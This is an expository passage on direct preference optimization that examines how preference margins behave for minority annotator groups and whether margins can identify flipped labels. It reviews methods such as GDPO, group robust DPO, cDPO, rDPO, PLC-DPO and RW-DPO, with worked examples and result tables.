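In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared margins for common and rare opinions. They built their data from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions on global issues with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. For the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, they had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions as small talk and write a reply for each possible opinion. They drew the chosen reply in proportion to its opinion's share in that country, and the rejected reply at random from the other opinions. In a majority pair, the chosen reply expresses the most common opinion on the question, and in a minority pair, the least common one.

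Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO at β = 0.1 and tracked the margins of majority and minority preference pairs on test data. In both models, the majority margins rose, while the minority margins were negative and kept falling. They conclude that DPO learns minority preferences poorly.

However, a model that fits the labels correctly also gives minority pairs negative margins. On a question about whether people associate nationalism with Americans, 71% answer yes and 29% no. Pairs that prefer "yes" therefore outnumber pairs that prefer "no" by about 2.5 to one, and the loss is lowest when the margin is 0.9 in favour of "yes". The ideal margin for every minority pair on this question is therefore −0.9. A positive margin would mean that the model favoured "no", contrary to the survey result.

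The harm comes from how far the policy has to move to reach that margin. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.9 multiplies the odds of writing "yes" instead of "no" by roughly 9,000. If the reference model matched the survey, the policy would now write "yes" more than 20,000 times for every "no". Yao and colleagues measured this kind of distortion with the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's opinions and the survey's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The results for Pythia-2.8B show that DPO made the match much worse than supervised fine-tuning had left it:

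| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In the paper's own method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), the model first writes a token for an opinion and then a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the probabilities of the opinion tokens to match the survey. The other part is a DPO loss on the replies, computed with the chosen opinion already in the context, so a pair that prefers "yes" no longer contradicts one that prefers "no". With GDPO, margins rose for both majority and minority pairs.

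The higher minority margins don't explain the better match with the survey. When Yao and colleagues trained with only the DPO part of the loss, the distribution of opinions did not improve, but the part that matches the survey narrowed the gap considerably. Margins under GDPO also differ from those under DPO. They measure how well the model expresses an opinion it has already stated, not how often it would state that opinion.

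### Margins by annotators' education

That experiment was designed so that the minority held a different opinion. *MixDPO: Modeling Preference Strength for Pluralistic Alignment* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead groups pairs by who labelled them, using two datasets that record annotators' backgrounds. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment covers several languages and cultures, but the paper uses only the English part.

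They trained Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset with DPO for one pass and compared mean margins by the annotators' level of education, using 425 held-out pairs per dataset. Some groups had means well above the micro average and others far below it. In both datasets, groups with few comparisons tended to have means below both the micro and macro averages.

A group's low margin is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. Imai and colleagues define the margin as the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, without the reference model. Their margin therefore includes any preference the model had before DPO, and a group's margin may already have been low then. Small groups also have noisy means. A group that supplied 5% of the 425 pairs would have about 21 pairs, and if individual margins had a standard deviation of 20 nats, the standard error of the group's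 mean would be 4.4 nats.

Their remedy, MixDPO, replaces the fixed β with a distribution of values that it learns during training, and needs no group labels. With h for the log-ratio difference, the loss on a pair is

loss = −log (average of σ(βh) over the distribution of β)

On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, every age, gender, education and employment group had a mean margin at least as high as under DPO, and the micro and macro averages both rose. But the margins are raw log-probability differences, which can grow in every group if the policy moves further from its starting point. A general rise doesn't show that the gaps between groups narrowed.

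MixDPO also improved the models' answers on PRISM. Against the supervised starting model, DPO had a win rate of 51.1%, while MixDPO had 59.6% with a log-normal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic HH, though, the gamma version cut Pythia's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%.

### How one group moves another group's margins

Im and Li's theory of margin dynamics explains how a small group's margins can lag behind those of other groups. In their formula, pairs with similar prompts raise each other's margins if they share a preference and lower them if they have opposite ones.

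Take 90 majority pairs and 10 minority pairs, all with the same two responses. Let the similarity be 1 between prompts from the same group and s between prompts from different groups. Every pair has the same gradient weight at the start of training, so the formula gives these initial speeds, in arbitrary units:

| Similarity s | Majority, if the groups agree | Minority, if the groups agree | Majority, if they disagree | Minority, if they disagree |
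|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 92 | 28 | 88 | −8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | −80 |

When the model represents the groups' prompts as unrelated, the minority's margins still grow, but slowly because it has few pairs. When the prompts overlap, the majority's pairs raise the minority's margins if the groups agree and lower them if they disagree. If they disagree, the minority's margins fall overall once s exceeds 1/9.

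That loss may be temporary. The majority's gradient weights shrink as its margins grow, and at s = 0.2 the minority's margins start to rise once the majority's weight falls below five-ninths of the minority's. Measuring margins early in training may therefore show a problem that more training would fix. At s = 1 the model cannot distinguish the groups, and the minority's margins settle at −2.2, the log-odds of ten votes against ninety.

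Yao and colleagues' DPO data were close to the last case. The prompt did not indicate which opinion the chosen reply would express, so majority and minority pairs on a question had nearly the same representation. GDPO puts the opinion into the context, which gives the model a way to separate them.

Im and Li assumed groups of equal size, so the unequal example extends their formula beyond what they tested. But they tested the prediction that margins grow more slowly when the data cover more concepts. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on statements about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, such as a risk-averse one, and found that both training and held-out margins grew faster with fewer personas. Conflict between personas was probably not the main reason, because the average similarity between different personas was close to zero after Im and Li removed the component that all the statements shared.

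A low margin can thus result from dilution alone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, similarly notes that a type of task that is rare in the data has little weight in the average loss, however clean its pairs are.

### Training for the worst group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average with the loss of the group that is doing worst. Their objective is

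minimise over policies π: the largest L_g(π) over all groups g

where L_g is the mean DPO loss on group g. In the opening example, if every pair had its group's mean margin, the losses would be 0.127 for the large group and 1.313 for the small one. Ordinary DPO would minimise their weighted average, 0.246, to which the large group contributes almost half. The robust objective is 1.313 and depends only on the small group.

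Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually:

1. Draw a pair at random from the pooled data.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in the group. Then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model on this pair, with the gradient multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

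The factor N/N_g removes the advantage large groups get from appearing more often. The weights then shift towards groups with a high accumulated loss. The prompt also names the group, which lets the model learn different preferences for different groups. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof covers training the last layer but not a whole language model.

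(The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.)

Simulations with two groups and 300 pairs separated the effect of group size from the effect of difficulty. The robust method was compared with ordinary DPO and with a version of DPO that weighted each pair by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, 20% against 80%, size weighting did nearly as well as the robust method. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, size weighting had no effect, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. But in some variants, the robust version of IPO overfitted and chose worse actions than plain IPO, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

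Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B with IPO and with its robust version on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The most popular answer was the chosen response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. Averaged over five seeds, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and its losses were more even across countries.

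The two countries that did worst under IPO already had the lowest ranking accuracy before preference training began. A lack of data probably doesn't explain their poor results. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, the two were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, while China had only 309.

The robust objective can also focus training on a group whose loss more training cannot reduce. If a group's annotators split evenly and nothing in the prompts predicts how they will vote, the group's loss cannot fall below 0.693 on new pairs. The algorithm would keep raising that group's weight at the expense of the others. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the worst case may lower average performance, and they offer a variant that balances worst-case and average performance.

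### Separating neglect from other causes

The right response to a low margin depends on its cause. Group robust training gives more weight to a group with many negative margins, assuming its labels are right. If the labels are wrong, for example because of random flips, the extra weight would teach the model the errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead measures the agreement between model and annotator as tanh(m/2), which is −0.46 at a margin of −1, and treats agreement values near −1 as cases where the model confidently contradicts the label.

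Neglect here means that the model serves a group worse than the available data would allow. Each of the other explanations predicts a different result in a controlled comparison on held-out pairs:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Retrain with an equal number of pairs from each group | The gap closes |
| Conflict with other groups | Retrain on the group alone, for the same number of passes | The group's margins rise |
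| Disagreement within the group | Collect several labels for each pair | Margins are close to the log-odds of the votes |
| Shorter responses | Compare pairs of similar length | The gap closes |
| Finer differences in quality | Compare pairs with similar external margins | The gap closes |
| A reference model that already agrees | Compare log-probabilities before and after DPO | The policy clearly favours the chosen responses |

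Margins can differ between groups of equal size for reasons other than neglect. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three levels of difficulty by the gap between the scores an AI judge had given the two responses, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each level. The pairs with large score gaps reached larger margins than those with small gaps. A group of annotators who compare similar responses could therefore have low margins even if the model doesn't neglect their data.

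Disagreement is hard to diagnose because most datasets have one anonymous label per pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a broad class, including maximum likelihood, can reliably estimate from such data how much people's preferences differ in strength and direction. An even split could come from annotators who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing views. Two judgments from the same person, even on different pairs, are enough to make the estimate possible.

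A group's mean margin can also hide variation within the group. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained a translation model with DPO on pairs that had a clear winner, then measured margins on held-out pairs of equal quality. The ideal margin for a tie is zero, but the margins were strongly positive or negative, with a standard deviation of about 9. The mean of such a group could be near zero even though almost every margin was far from it. Comparisons of group means therefore also need a measure of spread.

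The margin is a sum over tokens, so a group can have small margins simply because its responses are short. Dividing by length is a quick check, but comparing pairs of similar length is more reliable, since long and short responses may also differ in content.

A small margin can be harmless if the reference model already favours a group's chosen responses. Suppose the reference model favours one group's chosen responses by 30 nats and another group's rejected responses by 10. After DPO at β = 0.1, the groups have margins of 0.5 and 2. The policy now favours the chosen responses by 35 nats in the first group and by 10 in the second, so its preference is stronger in the group with the smaller margin. Imai and colleagues' margin would show this, but finding how much of the preference came from training also requires the implicit reward margin.

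If a gap remains after all these comparisons, neglect is the most likely explanation, but only the model's answers can confirm it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show what to test in those answers. They trained models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. At each checkpoint, they checked which side the model took by default and whether it could take either side when told to.

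As training continued, the models took the favoured side more often and became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when asked. GPT-4.1 mini showed both effects under DPO. Both effects also appeared on topics absent from the training data. Most failures to follow the instruction occurred on questions where the model no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the side the models took by default mostly unchanged.

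A model with a negative margin on minority pairs may give the majority view by default but still express the minority view when asked, or it may no longer be able to express the minority view even when asked. A developer may accept the first effect, but the second is a loss of capability. Telling them apart requires the model's answers to both neutral prompts and prompts that request the minority view.

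### Finding neglected groups without labels

These comparisons require a group label for each pair, and many datasets have none. Anthropic HH, for example, does not identify its annotators. Labels for subject matter are easier to add afterwards. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o state the principle behind each choice in 300 pairs from Anthropic HH, and GPT-4 then condensed these principles into 23 statements in seven categories, such as health and safety. A developer could compute a mean margin for each category, but would miss any neglected group whose pairs are spread across the categories.

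Another approach is to cluster low-margin pairs and look for what each cluster's pairs have in common. No published study appears to have done this with DPO margins and checked whether the clusters were neglected data. The nearest work describes preferences in general, without selecting pairs by DPO margin. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into separate features, to find what annotators in seven datasets preferred. A small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal. *RewardExplainer* (2026) clustered explanations of a reward model's choices on 100 pairs and found 15 recurring patterns, including a preference for answers that end with a short summary.

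Researchers who study classifiers call this task slice discovery, and their methods could carry over to DPO. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group test examples that the training data influence in similar ways, so that the errors in a group are likely to have the same cause. Im and Li's formula suggests that a DPO version could group held-out pairs whose margins respond to the same training pairs. Some human labelling can also help. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) identified several known groups of errors in toxicity classification using only 2–10% of the group labels.

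The same research shows where clustering can go wrong. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses separate validation data because models fit their training examples so well that the remaining errors are uninformative. This is a reason to cluster held-out margins. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) notes that misclassified examples may have nothing in common. A cluster may also contain only a category's failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do no worse than usual on the whole category it seems to represent. If a cluster of low-margin pairs looks like medical advice, the next step is therefore to measure the margins of all medical pairs.

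Chance will also produce clusters with low means. With 50 clusters of 40 pairs each and a standard deviation of 2 for individual margins, the lowest cluster mean would be about 0.7 below the overall mean if pairs were assigned to clusters at random. Recomputing that cluster's mean on new held-out pairs would show whether the gap is real.

A developer who then trains with the clusters can use random cluster labels as a control. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) ran this test on film preferences with a reinforcement learning method. Using clusters raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and reduced the gap between the best and worst clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The accuracy gain disappeared when the cluster labels were fully random.

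## Tests with flipped labels: whether margins identify wrong labels

A model that has learned the general pattern in its preference data should give a negative margin to a pair whose label breaks that pattern, until it memorises the label. A developer could then find wrong labels by looking for negative margins. Researchers test this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and checking whether the margins identify the swapped pairs. The margins carry some information about which pairs were swapped. But in the most detailed test on a language model trained with DPO, a margin threshold missed about 70% of the swapped pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had correct labels.

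### When to measure the margin

In the first few steps of training, the model has learned too little for its margins to separate flipped pairs from correctly labelled ones. After many passes, a large enough model has memorised the flipped pairs too, and their margins are as positive as those of the other pairs. Any useful signal appears between these two stages, and how long it lasts depends on the model, the learning rate and the number of passes.

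Memorisation doesn't affect held-out margins. The margins logged during the first pass are held-out, because the model hasn't yet trained on the pairs it scores, but it is barely trained when it scores the first batches and much better by the last. Another method is to train several models, each with a different part of the data left out, and score each pair with the model that didn't train on it. Similarly trained models then score all the pairs. These models still train on flipped pairs, but if the flips are random, most of the held-out margins keep the correct sign.

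### What a single label can reveal

Even a model that predicted exactly what share of annotators prefer each response could not identify every flip, because people disagree. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer response A, that 100 annotators label the pair, and that 20% of labels are flipped at random. On average, 26 labels will favour B, of which 18 are flipped votes for A and 8 are genuine votes for B. A label for B is therefore a flip 69% of the time. That figure is 37% if 70% of annotators prefer A, and 96% if 99% do. A label that contradicts the model is thus strong evidence of a flip only when a large majority of annotators prefer the same response.

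*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit on how well flipped labels can be identified. If a pair has a true margin d and is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess from one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. To recover every flip among n pairs, the true margins have to be on the order of log n. For 20,000 pairs that is about 9.9, which corresponds to 99.995% agreement among annotators. Few preferences are that clear, so it isn't possible to identify every wrong label in an ordinary dataset.

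### Forerunners with separate reward models

The idea was first tried on external margins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic HH, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten score differences. They read a mean well below zero as a sign of an incorrect label, a mean near zero as ambiguity, and a high mean as a strong preference. In one ambiguous pair, with a mean of 0.0027, the replies to a request for a running routine were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" In a pair with a strong preference, a refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 above a reply that gave it.

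About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, although all ten models had trained on them. The standard deviation was less useful for finding errors because it rose for the strongest preferences as well as for the most doubtful labels.

To check the means, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by mean and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched the recorded ones for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% of those with means near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

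They also trained new reward models on subsets of the training data. A model trained on pairs from the bottom fifth did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels of those pairs improved it. This is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it seems, because the pairs were in the bottom fifth for contradicting the majority pattern. A model trained on them alone would learn the opposite pattern whether the labels were mistakes or minority opinions. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't have this problem, but GPT-4 also makes errors.

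*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tracks each pair's loss over several epochs. Ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest margin. The paper associates a loss that stays high with wrong labels and a loss that fluctuates with ambiguous pairs. In one test, 40% of the labels were deliberately flipped. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, 78% had flipped labels.

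They also warn of confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its own mistakes by discarding the pairs whose labels conflict with its predictions and training on the rest. To counter this, they train two models side by side, and each selects the low-loss pairs that the other trains on. This raised the figure from 78% to 83%. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic HH flipped, the paired method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own data.

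Zhang and colleagues applied the same scheme to DPO with two policies, ordering the pairs by implicit margin (without β). With 40% of the labels flipped, this method beat plain DPO on 51% of the prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and lost on 14%. However, they report the share of flipped labels among high-loss pairs only for reward models, so this result does not show how well implicit margins identified the flipped labels.

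### Base rates and the precision of a cut

Three numbers measure how well a margin cutoff identifies flipped pairs. The detection rate is the share of flipped pairs it flags, the false-flag rate is the share of correct pairs it flags, and the precision is the share of flagged pairs that are flipped. Precision depends on how common flips are as well as on the other two rates.

Take 1,000 pairs with 200 flips, and a cut that flags 70% of the flips and 20% of the correct pairs. It flags 140 flips and 160 correct pairs, so its precision is 47%. If the developer drops all 300 flagged pairs, 60 wrong labels remain among 700, and the error rate falls from 20% to 8.6%. If the developer reverses their labels instead, the 60 missed flips remain and 160 correct labels become wrong, which makes 220 errors where there were 200. The table applies the same cut to other flip rates:

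| Flip rate | Precision | Error rate after dropping flagged pairs | Error rate after reversing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| 20% | 47% | 8.6% | 22.0% |
| 40% | 70% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

Reversing the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Dropping the flagged pairs reduces the error rate whenever the cut is better than chance, but it also discards correct data. At a flip rate of 5%, it removes 190 good pairs along with 35 bad ones.

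A method's precision is higher in a test with many planted flips than it would be in a cleaner dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the ordinary reward model detected 78% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct ones. With the same two rates and 10% flips, its precision would fall from 78% to about 37%.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the overall flip rate ε but not which labels are wrong, the loss itself can allow for errors. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

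cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the correction unbiased. Averaged over random flips at rate ε, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The cDPO loss does not have this property. Random flips already pull the loss-minimising margin towards zero, and cDPO pulls it further. For a pair on which 95% of people agree and 20% of the labels are flipped, the margins that minimise each loss over many labels are:

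| Loss | Loss-minimising margin |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 2.94 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 1.21 |
| cDPO on flipped labels | 0.67 |
| rDPO on flipped labels | 2.94 |

When each pair has only one label, cDPO and rDPO affect margins differently. The cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2, so it stops margins from growing without limit. But it pulls a flipped pair towards a margin of 1.39 in favour of the wrong response. Under rDPO, a pair's gradient weight at ε = 0.2 approaches 0.33 as its margin grows, whereas under DPO it approaches zero. A model that can fit each pair separately would therefore widen every margin without limit under rDPO.

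rDPO did better than cDPO in tests with deliberately flipped labels. Qu and colleagues compared each with plain DPO in the Llama-2-7B experiments in which IPO did poorly. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, rDPO won 45% of its comparisons with DPO and lost about 13%, while cDPO won 14% and lost 36%. Neither loss can identify which labels are wrong, because both use the same ε for every pair.

### Learning a weight from the margin

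Three methods from 2026 use the margin to treat each pair differently. Qu and colleagues published theirs, PACMR-DPO, in July. It gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, so it can reduce the influence of a suspicious label but cannot reverse it. The weight is

weight = σ(a × m + b)

where a small neural network computes a and b from the margin m and from the sum of the two implicit rewards. The sum is there because the same margin could arise from two responses that have both gained probability or two that have both lost it, and this might say something about the noise.

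The network needs a training signal, and clean labels may not be available. Qu and colleagues use consistency instead. They translate prompts from English to Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should leave the better response the same. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the margins and weights for a batch, and make a trial update of the policy with the weighted DPO loss.
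2. Take a second batch and note which response the trial policy prefers for each original prompt. Leave out pairs on which it gives neither response a probability of at least 60%.
3. Measure how well the trial policy repeats those verdicts on the translated prompts.
4. Adjust the network to give more weight to training pairs whose updates improve this consistency.
5. Recompute the weights and update the policy for real.

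The table shows the average weights after training with planted flips. The last two columns are the share of the total weight that flipped pairs still had, calculated from these averages, and the win rate against plain DPO:

| Data and flip rate | Mean weight, correct pairs | Mean weight, flipped pairs | Flips' share of total weight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.715 | 0.331 | 10% | 61.6% |
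| TL;DR, 30% | 0.687 | 0.391 | 20% | 61.1% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.565 | 0.413 | 33% | 61.1% |
| Anthropic HH, 20% | 0.535 | 0.386 | 15% | 65.1% |
| Anthropic HH, 30% | 0.542 | 0.402 | 24% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic HH, 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% | 40.6% |

On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the weights roughly halved the influence of the flipped pairs. On Anthropic HH with 40% flipped, the weights hardly distinguished flipped pairs from correct ones, yet the method won 41% of its comparisons with DPO and lost about 17%. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the flipped labels.

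Much of the benefit came from the margin alone. Qu and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight of σ(m), using no network and no translated prompts. These models won 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% of comparisons on TL;DR at the three flip rates, and 62.6%, 63.9% and 37.5% on Anthropic HH. The learned weights were clearly better in some settings, such as TL;DR with 40% flips, and made no difference in others. Average weights also give no information about individual pairs, and the paper's main results include no detection rate or precision.

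### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

In August, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, went further and let the training reverse a label. Their method first standardises the margin against recent batches:

z = (m − running mean) / running standard deviation

It then scores three explanations: the label is clean, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie. The clean score rises with z, the flip score falls with z, and the tie score is highest when z is zero. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The clean weight multiplies the usual DPO loss, −log σ(m). The flip weight multiplies the loss for the opposite label, −log σ(−m). The tie weight multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero. The method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training and whenever no explanation stands out.

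Because the method subtracts the running mean, it can give a high flip weight to a pair whose margin is positive but low relative to recent margins. Suppose that recent margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.2 then has a z of −0.8. With the settings from the main experiments and equal starting weights for the three explanations, its flip weight would be about 85%, even though the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

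Cho and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one (0.5 is chance). With 20% of labels flipped, the AUROC was 0.731, and flip weights averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others.

The method did much worse in a second test, which planted the flips in hard pairs. At a flip rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.293, which means that flipped pairs usually looked more trustworthy than the rest. It reached chance level at 20% flips and 0.592 at 30%. One possible reason for the poor results is that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the margin. If the model already favored the rejected response in a hard pair, the swap would make the label match the model's preference. At 5% flips, "flipped" was the most likely explanation for 26% of all pairs, so the precision would have been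 at most 19% even if those pairs had included every planted flip. Cho and colleagues caution that the unmarked pairs include natural errors and that the weights are training signals, not an audit of the data.

The tie weight also responded to ambiguity, though weakly. On MultiPref, which has several human labels per pair, the average tie weight rose from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. When Cho and colleagues mixed in pairs with exactly equal scores, the flip weight identified them slightly better (AUROC 0.659) than the tie weight did (0.619). A low margin therefore does not distinguish wrong labels from arbitrary labels on tied pairs.

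Models trained with PLC-DPO performed well despite flipped labels. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped and compared it with a DPO model trained on the original labels. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO won 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of comparisons, with a standard error of about 5 points because there were so few prompts. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO on the original labels and won around 70% of comparisons when both were trained on data with 30% flips. ROPO, which discards suspicious pairs but never reverses them, won about 69% at that flip rate, so reversing labels added little there.

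### Reliability weights

The third method, RW-DPO, appeared in October in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. It gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the label as

w × σ(m) + (1 − w) × σ(−m)

The method is ordinary DPO at w = 1, ignores the label at w = 0.5, and reverses it at w = 0. It computes w from the paper's agreement score, tanh(m/2), after dividing the margin m by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the mean, so it can lower w only for pairs with negative margins.

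A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the scaled margin falls below a cutoff, which was −0.85 in the language model experiments. If the margins have a spread of 1.2, for example, the method flags pairs with margins below about −1.02. The further a margin falls below the cutoff, the lower the weight. Training alternates between updating the weights from the current margins and updating the policy with the current weights. In the chosen setting, w could not fall below 0.54, so the method never reversed a label. But a pair at that weight pushes the policy less than a tenth as hard as it would under DPO.

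The test used 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B, β = 0.01 and three random seeds. It measured the flags during the second of two passes:

| Flip rate | Pairs flagged | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 30.7% | 11.4% | 40% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 50% |

The precision was well above the flip rate, the level expected from random flagging, but the cut missed seven in ten flipped pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, dropping the flagged pairs would reduce the error rate only to about 16%, and reversing their labels would increase it to about 23%, so reducing their weight was a sensible choice.

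In the paper's simulations, where a simple linear model fits the data by design, the same approach worked far better. When the simulations limited flips to pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 in either direction, the approach flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and only 0.8% of the correct ones. It can find flips when the margins are accurate and the preferences are clear. But a language model's margins are much less accurate, and most real preferences are less clear.

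Timing also mattered in the language model results. After one pass, precision was between 17% and 42%, depending on the flip rate, and the win rate against clean-label DPO fell as the flip rate rose. After two passes, precision was higher and the win rate no longer fell. The one-pass runs used a different cut, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that one pass was too early to flag wrong labels well and that two passes were not yet too late.

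The table shows how often each method beat DPO trained for two passes on the original labels:

| Method | No planted flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed about equally well but corrected different pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, 43% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, compared with 20% for PLC-DPO, which is no better than chance. PLC-DPO's result seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.731 that Cho and colleagues found, but they recorded the weights during training, whereas the later paper recalculated the weights from the final model after two passes. By then the model may have memorised many of the flipped labels.

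Both methods had higher win rates than DPO even when no labels had been flipped, so their advantage does not depend on finding the planted flips. Perhaps they corrected natural errors or limited the margins. Their accuracy on clean test pairs was lower than DPO's. With 30% flips, it was about 61% for both methods, compared with 65% for DPO. A single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the answers in this test and in most of Cho and colleagues' tests, so a bias peculiar to that model could have affected both sets of win rates.

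### Why real label errors are harder to find

Reward models disagree with many of the labels in public preference datasets, which is a reason to look for wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* scored five of these datasets with a separate reward model. In four, including UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. In the fifth, which contains only code, it agreed more often, probably because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. Cho and colleagues ran a different reward model on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and it disagreed with 22.9% of the labels.

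Reward models make mistakes too, so how often they disagree with the labels doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, the reward model is right on 85% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The model and the labels will disagree on 22% of pairs, but the label will be wrong in only 39% of those. Pairs whose responses are close in quality add further disagreements in which neither the label nor the model is clearly wrong.

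Natural errors also complicate the tests with planted flips. If 10% of labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 20% at random, 2% of all pairs go from wrong to right. In the scoring, those 2% count as flips to be found, and the 8% that remain wrong count as correct pairs. Flagging one of the 8% counts as a mistake, even though its label is wrong. The measured precision may therefore understate the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

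A larger difficulty is that real annotators do not make errors at random. They may favour long answers or a confident tone, and a model can learn these habits as easily as it learns real quality. For example, suppose the longer answer is worse in 300 pairs, but annotators choose it in 200 of them. A model that treats these pairs alike will fit the two-to-one split with a margin of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of the longer answer. The 200 wrong labels will then have margins of 0.69 and the 100 correct labels −0.69, so a search for negative margins would flag all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones.

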